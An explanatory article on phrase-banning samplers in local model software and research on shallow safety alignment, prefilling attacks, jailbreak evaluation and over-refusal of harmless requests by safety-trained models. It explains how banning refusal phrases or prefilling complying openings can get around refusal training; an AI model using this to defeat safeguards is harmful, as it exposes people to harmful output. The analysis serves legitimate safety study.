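# Phrase banning in local language models and what it shows about refusal

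## How local software bans phrases while a model writes

Some programs for running language models on one's own computer offer phrase banning, which lets the user list words or phrases the model may not use. When the model writes one of them, the program deletes it and continues from where it began with other words. People first used the feature against clichés. KoboldCpp, one of these programs, introduced it in a release subtitled the "shivers down your spine edition".

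The list can hold any phrase, including the stock sentences models use to turn down harmful requests. A refusal is any response that declines a request, with or without such a sentence, and many developers train their models to refuse before releasing them. According to the shallow safety alignment hypothesis, this training mainly changes the first few tokens of a response. If so, a feature built to prevent bad prose might also get around safety training without changing the model. How far it can do so depends on what the model writes in place of the banned phrase, which depends on how the software picks words.

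### From probabilities to text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the result. Turning probabilities into text this way is called decoding, and the part of the software that picks each token is called the sampler.

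*Controlling GPT-3 with Logit Bias*, an early account by Latitude, the company behind the text-adventure game AI Dungeon, uses a question about the capital of France as an example. GPT-3, the OpenAI model that the game used, had a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. It gave " Paris" a probability of 41%, "par" 13%, and candidates such as " The" much less. The space before " Paris" is part of the token. "Paris" without the space was a different token, and the lower-case " paris" had no token of its own, so GPT-3 had to build it from " par" and "is".

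The simplest sampler always takes the most probable token, but most samplers choose partly at random. In a proposal for a new sampler, the developer p-e-w (2024) sorted nearly all the common ones into two families. Truncation samplers remove the least probable tokens, to keep out those that make no sense at that point. Distortion samplers change the shape of the probability distribution, to make the text more predictable or more varied. Min-p, a truncation sampler that plays a part in phrase banning, discards every token whose probability is below a set fraction of the top token's.

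The company behind a commercial chatbot runs both the model and the sampler, and users can change only the settings it exposes. Anyone can download and run the trained parameters, or weights, of an open-weight model, and whoever runs the model also runs the sampler. KoboldCpp's *Recent changes to Home* (2025) notes that the program works without an internet connection and that anyone can review and compile its source code. A user who dislikes a rule in the sampler can therefore rewrite it. The model's developer doesn't control this stage, because training determines the probability of each token but can't make the sampler accept the most probable one.

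### Banning single tokens

The older way to keep a word out of the text is to act on its token. A model's raw output consists of scores called logits, one for each token, and the probability of token *i* is

p_i = e^(z_i) / Σ_j e^(z_j)

where z_i is its logit. A logit bias adds a fixed number *b* to one of these scores, which multiplies that token's odds by e^b. Latitude tried this on the French question. A bias of −1 brought " Paris" down from 41% to about 20%, still just ahead of " par" at 18%. With a bias of −10, GPT-3 wrote " paris" in lower case. When Latitude penalised " par" as well, the answer turned into "France is a country". So the first effective penalty changed the spelling and left the answer alone. The second did remove the answer, but a worse one took its place.

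Token banning, the extreme case, sets a token's probability to zero wherever the token might appear. llama.cpp, the open-source engine that KoboldCpp builds on, has a setting for this. The code change *server : allow to specify tokens as strings in logit_bias* lets the user enter a whole string in the same field, but the software splits it into tokens. A penalty on "Hello, World!" therefore applies to each of its tokens separately, wherever that token might appear.

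Most of the trouble with token banning arises because tokens do not line up with words. *Antislop* (Paech, Roush and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "catatonic", which a model may build from the tokens "cat" and "atonic". Banning the first token also blocks every other word that starts with it.

Latitude, the developer of AI Dungeon, had already met the problem when it let players list words they did not want in their stories. One was "suddenly", which tended to come just before a player's character died. Latitude found three single-token variants of the word in GPT-3's vocabulary, differing in capitalization and leading space, and gave each a bias of −100. For words without a token of their own, it lowered the probability of their first token. The company acknowledged that this could keep acceptable but rare words out of the text.

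AI Dungeon later withdrew the feature. Its *About Banned Words* explains that a ban on "car" could miss "Car", which is a different token, while also suppressing "cartoon", "carry" and "scar". Players saw banned subjects turn up anyway and could not tell why. The second reason was that newer models no longer supported logit bias, so the bans had no effect on them. A game that depends on someone else's service can lose a decoding control in this way, but a person who has the weights on their own hard disk cannot.

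AI Dungeon now tells players to write instructions to the model instead, but warns that "don't talk about this" often works badly. Paech and colleagues also say that naming the unwanted words in an instruction can backfire.

KoboldCpp began with a crude form of token banning. An older manual, KoboldAI's *KoboldCpp*, describes an option that removed every token containing a given string. In its example, banning "a" and "e" made the model write without either letter. This can work for blocking a stray bracket, but not a phrase made of ordinary words.

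### Going back to the start of the phrase

Phrase banning avoids most of this damage because it acts only after the whole phrase has appeared. Paech and colleagues, who published their Antislop sampler in October 2025, give the fullest description. Their paper, *Antislop*, later appeared at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. They call phrasing that models overuse "slop".

Suppose the list contains "voice barely above a whisper", and the model has got as far as "her voice barely above a". Nothing happens yet. The sampler keeps a record of the tokens so far, and of the probabilities it drew them from, and scans the text after each new token. When "whisper" arrives, the match is complete. The sampler goes back to the position where "voice" stood and lowers the probability of that token there:

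p_new = p_old × 10^(−10s)

The ban strength, *s*, is set by the user between 0 and 1. At 0 the probability stays the same, and at 1 the sampler divides it by ten billion, which amounts to a hard ban. The sampler then draws again from the adjusted probabilities, using min-p to keep out incoherent candidates. If it draws "tone", the model continues from "her tone" and the scanning continues.

The software penalizes the first token of the phrase, as in AI Dungeon's scheme, but at one position only. "Voice" remains available everywhere else in the story. The model's weights and the text it wrote before the phrase stay the same.

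At strengths below 1, a banned word can still get through. Paech and colleagues designed the sampler this way because a strict ban damages the text when there is no good alternative. In their example, the list contains "tapestry", the strength *s* is 0.2, the min-p threshold is 0.1, and a user asks for an essay on tapestry weaving. The model begins "The art of Tapestry", which triggers backtracking. At that position, "Tapestry" had a probability of 0.99 and the runner-up, "Mural", had 0.0005. The penalty multiplies 0.99 by 10^(−2), which gives 0.0099. "Mural" is still only about 5% as probable as the reduced "Tapestry" (0.0005 / 0.0099 ≈ 0.05), which is below the 10% min-p cutoff. "Tapestry" is the only candidate left, so the sampler picks it again and marks this occurrence to be ignored, which stops it from backtracking to the same spot forever.

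The outcome is sensitive to *s*. A strength of 0.3 would reduce the probability of "Tapestry" to 0.00099. "Mural" would then be about half as probable as "Tapestry" and would pass the threshold, so an essay on tapestries might open with the art of murals. A distribution this one-sided is a sign that few continuations fit the context. In that situation, a soft ban lets the banned phrase through, while a hard ban forces a continuation to which the model gave a very low probability.

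The list can contain patterns as well as fixed strings. Paech and colleagues used regular expressions, a notation for describing families of strings, to catch sentences like "It's not X, it's Y". When a pattern matches, the sampler finds the token containing the first character of the match and backtracks to it.

### KoboldCpp and ExLlamaV2

Hobbyist software had phrase banning about a year before the paper came out. KoboldCpp added it to its existing token-banning feature in version 1.76, in October 2024. That version accepted up to 48 phrases and ignored capitalization. Text appeared on screen after a slight delay, proportional to the length of the longest banned phrase, because the program had to hold back words it might need to retract.

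ExLlamaV2, a library for running models on consumer graphics cards, also accepts a list of banned strings. The example in its documentation gives the model the opening "You can lead a horse to water" and bans "make it drink". Paech and colleagues describe the mechanism as similar to their own, except that the ban is hard. With a hard ban, the word could not come back in the tapestry essay. KoboldCpp's release notes likewise describe phrases as "prevented from being generated" and mention no adjustable strength, so the soft ban seems to be the main difference between the Antislop sampler and these two.

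The feature has changed little since. KoboldCpp's wiki still describes backtracking and regeneration, and suggests logit bias for advanced users who want to make a single token rarer without banning it. Version 1.114, released in May 2026, added an experimental mode that serves several requests at once. Phrase banning does not work in that mode, which supports only basic samplers that carry no state from one token to the next. KoboldCpp's release notes from April to June 2026 record no other change to the feature. A later copy of the ExLlamaV2 documentation keeps the horse-and-water example. In ExLlamaV2, the generator is the component that takes the banned strings, and early documentation for the successor library, ExLlamaV3, lists it among the parts carried over.

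In *Banned Tokens*, a list of clichés that users can paste into their software, Sukino warns that many programs and online services can ban only individual tokens, not whole phrases. Using the list there "will break the model", because the software splits each phrase into common words and bans them all.

### What the tests on clichés measured

Paech and colleagues measured which phrases models overuse by having each model write 2,000 pieces of fiction from prompts posted on Reddit, then dividing the frequency of every word and short phrase by its frequency in human writing. In the fiction by Gemma 3 12B, an open-weight model from Google, the name "Elara" was 85,513 times as common as in human writing. After small words were removed, the sequence "heart hammered ribs" was 1,192 times as common. Many models overuse the same words. For example, "flickered" was among the 120 most overused words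 for 98.5% of the 67 models they examined.

Paech and colleagues then banned 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 such patterns in Gemma 3 12B and compared methods on 1,000 new stories per condition, with GPT-5 judging writing quality. The Antislop sampler removed every banned pattern and scored slightly higher on quality than the unmodified model. With the longest list, token banning lowered quality from a baseline of about 68 out of 100 to 28, and the stories filled up with repetition and misspellings. The difference between the two methods is large enough to be convincing even with an AI judge. The sampler's small gain is less certain, and the researchers ask for a replication with human raters.

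In a separate test, the researchers asked for a short story that used a banned phrase exactly three times, to see whether the soft ban would allow it. At a strength of 0.4, the sampler allowed the phrase on these requests and still suppressed about 90% of banned patterns in ordinary writing. No single setting therefore gives both full suppression and full compliance with such requests.

Banning phrases this way slows generation because the software discards finished text at every match, which can happen hundreds of times in one story when the list is long. The amount of text produced per second fell by 69% with 1,000 banned patterns and by 96% with 8,000. Paech and colleagues call these worst-case figures. Part of the slowdown came from the version they measured, which checks for banned patterns only at the end of each chunk of text. They did not time a list of a few dozen phrases, the size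 that KoboldCpp first allowed, but it would trigger far fewer restarts. For users who need speed, they offer a training method that changes the model's weights so that it avoids the patterns. This method suppressed 83% to 92% of the patterns in Gemma with almost no loss of quality.

All of this concerns style, and none of the tests measured refusals. Refusals appear only in the training pipeline, where a classifier detects them and keeps them out of the data. The ethics statement lists possible harms, including the suppression of dialects and minority styles and the evasion of AI-text detectors. It adds that the methods "do not target model safety filters and are not intended to bypass them". The paper also cites work that uses backtracking for safety, in a model trained to retract its own unsafe text. But users write the list of banned phrases, so the sampler's stated purpose doesn't limit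 what they can ban.

The 100% success rate means only that the listed strings no longer appeared. The model could still express the same content in another form, and users of these programs report that it sometimes does. In *Banned tokens list*, Bruhmomentis described banning a series of phrases about eyes, after which the model wrote "ojos", the Spanish word, instead. Another user replied that this was a classic problem, that some models produce typos such as "eyeglinted", and that it happens because the original continuation is too probable to suppress. These two forum posts are anecdotal, but Paech and colleagues cite a machine translation benchmark with a similar finding, in which models got around bans with small changes of spelling and related word forms. GPT-3 had done much the same when it answered " paris".

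## Experiments on how much refusal depends on its first words

A model that can't write its usual refusal phrase might refuse in other words, much as GPT-3 respelled Paris, or it might start to do what the user asked. The outcome depends on how much of the refusal is determined by its first words. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) reports the experiments behind the idea that the first words determine nearly all of it, and introduces the term "shallow safety alignment" for this.

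### The experiments behind shallow safety alignment

Qi and colleagues used models of about 7 billion parameters from two families, Meta's Llama 2 and Google's Gemma. Each family includes a base model, trained only to predict text, and an aligned model, which also had safety training. The test set, HEx-PHI, contains 330 harmful requests. The harmfulness rate is the share of answers that GPT-4 classified as harmful.

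The aligned models refused in nearly the same words each time. Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with one of two stock phrases in 96.1% of cases, and the aligned Gemma opened with a single phrase in 96.7%. To test the effect of such openings by themselves, the researchers prefilled the base models' responses, fixing the first tokens and letting the model continue. The Llama base model's harmfulness rate was 68.6% without a fixed opening and between 2.1% and 16.4% with each of five refusal openings. The Gemma base model's rate fell from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1%. In both families, adding a few words to an opening lowered the rate further.

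These base models had no safety training. But in ordinary text, people who decline to do something rarely do it in the next sentence, so a model that has learned to predict text will usually continue a refusal as a refusal. Safety training could therefore achieve most of its effect just by getting the model to start its response with a refusal.

To see whether training takes this shortcut, Qi and colleagues compared the aligned and base models token by token. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another:

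D = Σ_v p_aligned(v) × ln( p_aligned(v) / p_base(v) )

The sum runs over every token *v* in the vocabulary. Suppose there are only two tokens, and the aligned model gives the first a probability of 0.98 while the base model gives it 0.02. The divergence is then about 3.7. If the two models give it 0.60 and 0.58, the divergence is less than 0.001. The researchers showed both models the same harmful answers, which came from a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo with its safeguards broken, and calculated the divergence at each position. It was much higher over the first few tokens than later in the answer, where the aligned model predicted the next token much as the base model did.

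They then prefilled Llama-2-7B-Chat with the beginnings of those answers. Five tokens raised the share of harmful answers from near zero to 42.1%, and forty tokens raised it to 57.0%. Most of the effect came from the first five tokens. But even after forty tokens, more than 40% of the answers were not harmful, which suggests that the training had some influence further into the response.

In the base-model experiment, a refusal opening was enough to make most answers safe. Phrase banning can only prevent refusals that need such an opening, and the experiment doesn't show that safe answers need one.

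### Why training can stop at the first token

The argument for why shallow training passes safety tests rests on the chain rule of probability. Let *x* be a harmful request, *h* a harmful answer, h₁ its first token and h_rest everything after that. Then

π(h | x) = π(h₁ | x) × π(h_rest | x, h₁)

where π is the probability the model gives. Take some invented numbers, and let *h* stand for all harmful answers with the same first token. Before safety training, the two factors might be 0.5 and 0.8, so the model gives a harmful answer 40% of the time. Training can lower the first factor to 0.001 and leave the second alone. The product is now 0.0008, or one harmful answer in 1,250 attempts, and the model looks safe in any ordinary test. But if someone fixes the first token, the first factor becomes 1, and the model gives a harmful answer 80% of the time.

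The usual training methods do not correct refusal's dependence on its first words. As Qi and colleagues point out, people who write example responses have no reason to write one that begins to help with a crime and then refuses. Reinforcement learning rewards or penalizes the model for its own responses, but once the model nearly always opens with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful beginning, so the training almost never penalizes what would follow.

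Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, add an explanation based on how models learn. Training on an example refusal pushes up each correct token's logit in proportion to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model already gives that token. This factor is 0.98 for a first word that the base model gives a probability of 0.02, but only 0.01 for a later word that it gives 0.99 because the sentence can hardly continue otherwise. Lyu and colleagues prove that updates for later tokens become small under two common training methods, provided that the base model becomes almost certain of each next token after some point.

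Real models meet that condition only loosely. Lyu and colleagues measured the probabilities that the base versions of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B gave to refusals and harmful answers for 256 requests. The average probability rose sharply after the first few tokens, but the researchers describe values around 0.5, not close to 1. At 0.5, training still pushes with half its maximum strength. The theory explains why training strongly favours the early tokens, but it doesn't imply that the later ones are left untouched.

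### Fixing an opening and banning one

Prefilling and phrase banning both act on the first factor. Prefilling sets an opening that does not refuse, while a ban removes some of the refusing openings and leaves all others available. The table extends the invented example by supposing that one stock phrase accounts for 97% of the model's openings.

| How the response starts | No intervention | Complying start fixed | Stock phrase banned |
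|---|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal phrase | 0.970 | 0 | 0 |
| Some other refusal | 0.029 | 0 | 0.967 |
| Compliance | 0.001 | 1 | 0.033 |
| Chance of a harmful answer | 0.0008 | 0.8 | 0.027 |

The ban makes a harmful answer 33 times as likely, yet the model still refuses about 97% of the time. If the other refusals had an original probability of only 0.001, the same as compliance, the model would comply half the time after the ban. The result depends on the ratio between the probability of complying starts and that of the refusing starts the ban missed. How likely the model was to use its stock phrase does not determine that ratio.

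About 13 of Llama-2-7B-Chat's 330 responses did not open with either stock phrase. Without any attack, the model's harmfulness rate was between 0% and 1.5%, depending on the experiment. That is at most five harmful responses, so most of the 13 must have been harmless. This is only a small hint about what a ban would do, because 13 responses are very few and the model produced them without one.

Research on models' internal activity gives another reason to expect a ban to be weaker than prefilling. Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, trained a simple classifier to recognize harmful requests from a model's internal activity at the last token of the request. In the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B, prefilling a fixed complying opening cut refusals from 100% to 3%. The classifier rated the requests that the model now answered as no less harmful than those it had refused. This was almost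 inevitable, because prefilling can't alter activity that comes before the response. The model still represented the request as harmful, but this no longer led to a refusal. Among larger models, Qwen2.5-7B still refused 24% of the requests and the 14-billion-parameter Phi-3-medium 15%.

Kwon then strengthened the model's internal signal of harm at different points in a short stretch of response. Strengthening it over the first half brought refusals back to 42%, about as many as strengthening it over the whole stretch. Strengthening it over the second half brought back only 6%. This agrees with Qi and colleagues that the early tokens matter most, although the sensitive part is longer than one token. A base model without safety training depended on the fixed opening in a similar way. Kwon concludes that prefilling works mainly because language models continue whatever text is already there,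 and much less because it switches off some safety mechanism.

If that is right, phrase banning lacks most of what makes prefilling effective. After backtracking, the response contains no complying text to continue, and the model's representation of the request is unchanged. When Kwon used a weaker fixed opening, the model refused 41 of 70 requests, and the strength of the harm signal predicted which ones with modest accuracy.

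### What happens when the stock phrase is lost

*Refusal-Gated Decoding* (Howard, Su and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest recent evidence on what a model writes when it departs from its usual opening. The researchers raised the temperature instead of banning anything. Temperature is the number by which the software divides every logit before computing the probabilities. A temperature of 2 flattens the distribution, so the sampler picks unlikely openings more often.

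One experiment used harmful requests that Qwen2.5-7B refused when the sampler always chose the most probable token, and drew 10,190 responses at each temperature. Between temperatures 1 and 2, the share of responses with a recognized stock refusal opening fell from 72.5% to 47.3%, while the share of coherent responses that did not refuse rose only from 4.3% to 6.2%. Refusals in other words accounted for about 22 of the 25 percentage points that stock openings lost, and compliance or gibberish accounted for most of the rest.

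The pattern was similar in the other models, which included the recent Qwen3.8 and Gemma 4. On average across seven models and three sets of requests, 91.9% of refusals remained refusals at a temperature of 2. But with ten attempts per request, between 14.5% and 38.2% of the requests that a model had refused got at least one coherent response that was not a refusal. Such a response isn't necessarily harmful, and some of the requests were themselves harmless.

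High temperature is still an imperfect stand-in for a ban because it leaves the stock phrase available. A model with a very strong preference for the phrase can keep using it, and those may be the cases in which a ban would matter most. Howard and colleagues also found a sign that wording itself has some influence. They tracked an internal feature associated with refusal in Qwen2.5-7B. The feature was active at 56% of the first four token positions when the response repeated the model's usual refusal opening, and at 26% when the model opened with a different refusal. A reworded refusal may therefore be less stable, although the researchers did not test whether such responses complied later on.

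Models rarely switch from compliance to refusal on their own. Across the seven models, only 31 of 8,512 refusals opened as if the model were going to comply. This fits the chain-rule argument, since a model that almost never recovers from a complying start has had little training in doing so.

*On the Safety of Open-Sourced Large Language Models* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2023) reports the closest direct test. Suppressing negative words alone drew harmful answers to between 30% and 71% of requests across four older models, though this intervention went further than a ban does. Nobody seems to have published a controlled test of how KoboldCpp, ExLlamaV2 or the Antislop sampler affects refusals. The ratio in the invented example will remain unknown for any real model until someone tests that model on the same requests with and without a ban.

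A developer can also tie refusal to a single token on purpose. In *Refusal Tokens*, Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3 8B to begin every refusal with one special token and every ordinary answer with another. The software then produces the refusal token only if its probability exceeds a threshold the operator chooses. Moving the threshold changed how often the model refused, without retraining. The researchers also gave different tokens to different kinds of refusal, such as refusals of unsafe requests and of questions with missing information. Suppressing one of these tokens mostly affected refusals of that kind.

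When the software withholds the refusal token, the token for an ordinary answer usually takes its place. So although this looks like switching refusal off by banning one token, it also fixes a complying start, as prefilling does. Banning a stock phrase in ordinary language is different, because the phrase has many substitutes and most of them are also refusals. Even with the special tokens, Jain and colleagues warn that the link between token and refusal is "not guaranteed", and refusals of requests that treat the model as a person proved hard to suppress.

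### Newer models and models that reason first

Researchers still treat shallow alignment as a property of current models. *ShallowDefend*, an October 2026 paper on a new way to train models to refuse, takes it as known. In *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026) found that all 50 recent open-weight models they examined remained sensitive to a fixed opening, although some reasoning models resisted generic openings better. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, more cautiously describes the evidence as compatible with the shallow alignment hypothesis "in selected models and settings".

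The wording of refusals has changed more. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) reports that OpenAI's older model GPT-4o gave 144 refusals without an explanation, 72% of them identical, and that Llama 3.1 also relied on a nearly fixed sentence. Newer models vary their wording and give reasons. In terms of the table, this moves probability from the stock phrase to other refusals, so banning any one phrase would be less effective.

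In all the experiments so far, the first words of a response are also the ones that the model chooses first. Diffusion language models instead start with a row of blanks and fill in some of them at each step, in any order. In *Beyond Token Positions*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested two such models, LLaDA and Dream, by fixing a refusal sentence at different places in the response before the first step. At the beginning of the response, the sentence cut the harmfulness rate of the LLaDA base model from 86.3% to 7.7%. Three quarters of the way through, it still cut the rate to 41.9%. In the Dream base model, the same sentence lowered the rate from 66.5% to 10.9% at the beginning, but only to 60.4% at the later position. Fixing a refusal before generation starts can thus reduce harmful responses even when the refusal appears late in the text, but it works much better at the beginning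 in both models.

Wang and colleagues also studied unsafe answers from the aligned version of LLaDA. Refusal words appeared among the model's predictions during generation in 98% of these cases, but ended up in the text in only 4%. In safe answers, they ended up in the text in 98% of cases. The software's choice of which predictions to keep can therefore determine whether the model refuses or gives a harmful answer, at least in this kind of model.

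Reasoning models raise a different difficulty because they write out a chain of thought before they answer. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) tested four open models on 1,946 harmful or borderline requests. They generated five chains of thought for each request and five answers from each chain. In all four models, answers from the same chain agreed much more than answers from different chains, so the reasoning helps determine whether the model refuses.

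The researchers then took 32 requests whose outcome depended mainly on the reasoning, and regenerated the text from successive sentences to see when the outcome was settled. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small model trained to imitate a larger one's reasoning, this often happened in the first sentence. For one request, two first sentences with almost the same meaning led to opposite results. The model complied in nearly all of 15 continuations from one and refused in all 15 from the other. This is also shallow alignment, but the decisive words were the first words of the reasoning and contained no refusal phrase. In OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which was trained to reason about written safety policies, the outcome was settled more gradually. Once its reasoning was complete, its answers hardly varied, so a ban that acts on the opening of the final answer comes after the outcome is largely settled.

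## Studies of what a missing refusal phrase does and does not show

Banning a refusal phrase removes it from a model's responses, but a response without the phrase does not necessarily comply with the request. Researchers have often tested jailbreaks, which are methods of getting a model to answer requests that its developer trained it to refuse, by searching each response for a list of refusal phrases and recording a success if none appeared. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, calls such phrase matching a "weak proxy for actual compliance", because a response can avoid every phrase on the list and still give the user nothing useful.

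### Four kinds of response

Suppose a library's chatbot must not reveal the endings of detective novels, and a reader asks who the murderer is. The chatbot might respond in any of these ways:

| | Ending kept secret | Ending revealed |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal phrase present | "I can't tell you how it ends." | "I can't tell you how it ends, but the gardener's confession is very moving." |
| Refusal phrase absent | "The second chapter repays a careful reader." | "It was the gardener." |

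Phrase matching can only tell the rows apart, but the library needs to tell the columns apart. Phrase matching would wrongly count the hint about the second chapter as a success for the reader and the remark about the confession as a refusal.

Researchers know about both errors and often accept them because the method is cheap. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) checked about 215,000 responses against 30 phrases at no cost. It notes that the check can miss implicit refusals and misjudge responses that contain a refusal phrase but comply.

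### How often models decline without an explicit refusal

*You Shouldn't Have Asked* provides a taxonomy of refusals that separates what a response does from how it is worded. The researchers sent 200 harmful requests in 14 categories to 16 models and collected 3,200 responses. They first classified each response as full compliance, partial compliance or non-compliance, according to whether it delivered what the user had asked for, regardless of whether the model said it would help. They then classified the non-compliant responses by the reason given and by the wording. Explicit non-compliance contains words that directly negate the requested action. In implicit non-compliance, the model expresses only reluctance or discomfort, or the reader has to infer the refusal from a response that contains no refusal wording.

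Two of the researchers coded 100 responses by hand and agreed on every label for compliance. GPT-5.5 matched those labels in 95 of the 100 cases and then classified the full set. Models complied fully or partly with 21% of requests and did not comply with 77%. Safety filters outside the model blocked most of the rest. About 90% of the non-compliant responses were explicit and 10% implicit.

Of every 100 responses, about 69 were explicit refusals, 8 were implicit refusals and 21 complied at least partly. Anyone who set aside the explicit refusals and the blocked requests and counted the rest as compliance would be wrong about 8 of the remaining 29 responses, or more than a quarter. A real phrase list could do better or worse, because it might catch some expressions of reluctance but would miss explicit refusals in words that are not on the list.

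Lists of refusal phrases also go out of date. Among the OpenAI and Anthropic models in the study, those released in early 2024 apologized in more than 90% of their refusals, while those released in early 2026 apologized in at most 4%. A list built around apologies would catch most refusals by the older models but almost none by the newer ones.

Some developers now train models to give safe answers that need no refusal. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe the method that OpenAI used for GPT-5. During reinforcement learning, each response receives a reward

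r = h × s

where *h* is its helpfulness and *s* its safety, both between 0 and 1. A detailed harmful answer might have *h* = 1 and *s* = 0, and so earn nothing. A bare refusal with *h* = 0.1 and *s* = 1 earns 0.1, while a safe general overview with *h* = 0.6 earns 0.6 (the numbers are invented). The training therefore favours the overview. For example, OpenAI's policy allows a broad summary of commonly known methods in response to a question about how car thieves work. Such an answer withholds the dangerous details without any refusal phrase, which leaves a phrase ban nothing to act on.

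### Phrase matching compared with judged harm

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, measured how far phrase matching can mislead. They tried eight jailbreak methods on three small open-weight models, using the same 50 harmful requests each time. They evaluated the responses by phrase matching and also with a judge, the model Qwen3-30B, which followed an existing scoring scheme called StrongREJECT. In that scheme, a response scores

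z = (1 − r) × (s + c − 2) / 8

where *r* is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and *s* and *c* rate how specific and how convincing the response is, from 1 to 5. A score above 0.5 counted as a successful jailbreak. A vague response with *s* = 2 and *c* = 3 scores 0.375 and fails, but it passes phrase matching if it contains no listed phrase.

Averaged over all methods and models, the success rate was 68.3% by phrase matching and 26.8% according to the judge. For one method that relied on translation, the figures were 96.0% and 2.7%. The researchers read 50 of the responses to that method and found that 31 merely translated the request back into English. Phrase matching also undercounted successes. With another method, it counted 46 of 50 requests as successes on one model, while the judge counted all 50. For at least four requests, the judge must have found a harmful answer in a response that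 contained a refusal phrase.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *JailMeter*, collected GPT-4o mini's responses to jailbreak prompts, discarded those with a refusal phrase, and labelled 330 of the others by hand. By Mu's count, only 73 of these, or 22%, were complete answers to the harmful question. The other 78% were not necessarily harmless, since a response that gave half of a harmful answer would not count as complete.

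An AI judge can also be wrong. When Huang and colleagues applied StrongREJECT to these responses with GPT-4o mini as the judge, it agreed with the human labels 81% of the time. Labeling every response a failed jailbreak would have agreed 78% of the time. The judge also missed about three quarters of the successful jailbreaks. Mu repeated the comparison with a different judge model and got 93% agreement. The best method in Mu's study, which splits each harmful question into smaller ones and scores them separately, reached 95%. An overly strict judge would make the 26.8% in the study by Nguyen and colleagues too low, but it would not account for the responses that only translated the request.

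None of these responses came from a phrase ban. A ban leaves the request as the user wrote it, so the model should be less likely to mistake it for a translation exercise, but may be more likely to refuse in other words. The percentages therefore show how unreliable phrase matching can be, but do not estimate how often a ban would lead to harmful answers.

A fair test of a ban also has to allow for chance. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 unaltered requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat 100 times each, at the default temperature of Ollama, a program for running models locally. Every request got at least one response without a listed refusal phrase. The judge found at least one harmful response for half of the requests, while the researchers, reading the responses informally, put the figure at about 42%. If each attempt has an independent probability *p* of producing a harmful answer, the probability of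 at least one in *K* attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. With *p* = 0.01 and 90 attempts, this is about 60%. Someone who keeps retrying with a ban might credit it with an answer that would have appeared without it, so the comparison needs the same number of attempts without the ban.

### Refusal and harmfulness inside the model

Studies of models' internal activity suggest that refusal is more than a habit of wording, so a model without its usual words may still have a reason to refuse. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined harmful requests that models accepted and harmless requests that they refused. At the last token of the user's request, the internal activity depended mainly on whether the request was harmful. Even harmful requests that the model went on to accept resembled other harmful requests at this point. At the end of the full prompt,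 a few formatting tokens later, the activity depended mainly on whether the model was about to refuse.

The researchers also asked models whether a harmless request could cause harm. Strengthening the internal signal for harmfulness changed the answer from no to yes. Strengthening the signal for refusal made models refuse harmless requests but usually left the answer at no. This is better evidence than the resemblance alone because it shows that the two signals have different effects.

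In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) found the same separation in five model families. It varies by layer, a stage of the model's computation. In Llama-3.1-8B, the signals were closely aligned in the middle layers and nearly unrelated in the late ones. During some successful jailbreaks, the harmfulness signal was weak while the model read the request but strong while it wrote the harmful response. They conclude that the model recognizes harmful content as it produces it. However, they derived the harmfulness signal by comparing harmful text with harmless text, so it may partly reflect the subject matter.

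*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) also locates harm detection and refusal in different layers of a multilingual model. The signal for harm was strongest at layer 9, while the change that accompanies a refusal was about six times as large at layer 18 as at layer 11. The signal and the change were almost unrelated at every layer, which helps explain how a model can detect harm about equally well in several languages and still refuse more often in some than in others.

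A phrase ban does not change this earlier activity, so the model may still be about to refuse when the ban blocks its usual wording. That would fit the many reworded refusals in the temperature experiments. But a strong harmfulness signal does not guarantee a refusal, as Kwon's prefilling experiments also showed.

A model can also retain information that it refuses to give. Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025), in *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, studied three small models and questions they often refuse, such as the average IQ of a country's population. They obtained the models' answers with jailbreak prompts. Then they gave each model a neutral sentence that did little more than name the country, and used linear regression to predict the jailbroken answer from the model's internal activity. For average IQ, the correlation between the predicted and jailbroken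 answers exceeded 0.8. Regressions fitted to the base models sometimes also worked on the aligned models.

In those cases, the model had learned to withhold an answer, but training had not removed the association behind it. The answers may be only prejudices, and the researchers did not treat them as facts. Predictions were less accurate for political figures and made-up names. The study covered only numerical attributes, so it does not show whether instructions for a harmful task persist in the same way. Even if they do, blocking one refusal phrase may not make the model produce them.

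### When the refusal is a mistake

Many people who want fewer refusals have harmless requests. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, explain how safety training can make models refuse these too. One of their examples is a request for help with a fake testimonial video. Most of its wording is harmless, including "create a video" and "can you help me", but a model trained to refuse the whole request can also learn to associate this wording with refusal.

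To test this, the researchers had GPT-4o remove the harmful parts of harmful training requests. An "uncensored" version of Llama 3 8B, which seldom refuses, refused 3.6% of the resulting harmless requests. After training on refusals alone, it refused all of them. When training gave most of the weight to ordinary requests with helpful answers, it still refused 71%. It refused 45% of loose paraphrases that dropped some of the original details, so refusals became less common as the requests moved further from the training examples.

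The effect can extend to requests that have nothing to do with harm. Before safety training, the same model refused none of a set of grade-school maths problems. After training that included about 22,000 ordinary instructions, it refused 96%. When Xue and colleagues replaced those instructions with 248 harmless requests modelled on the harmful ones, the rate fell to 1%. But the share of harmful requests that got past the model's refusals on one test rose from 1.4% to 8.0%.

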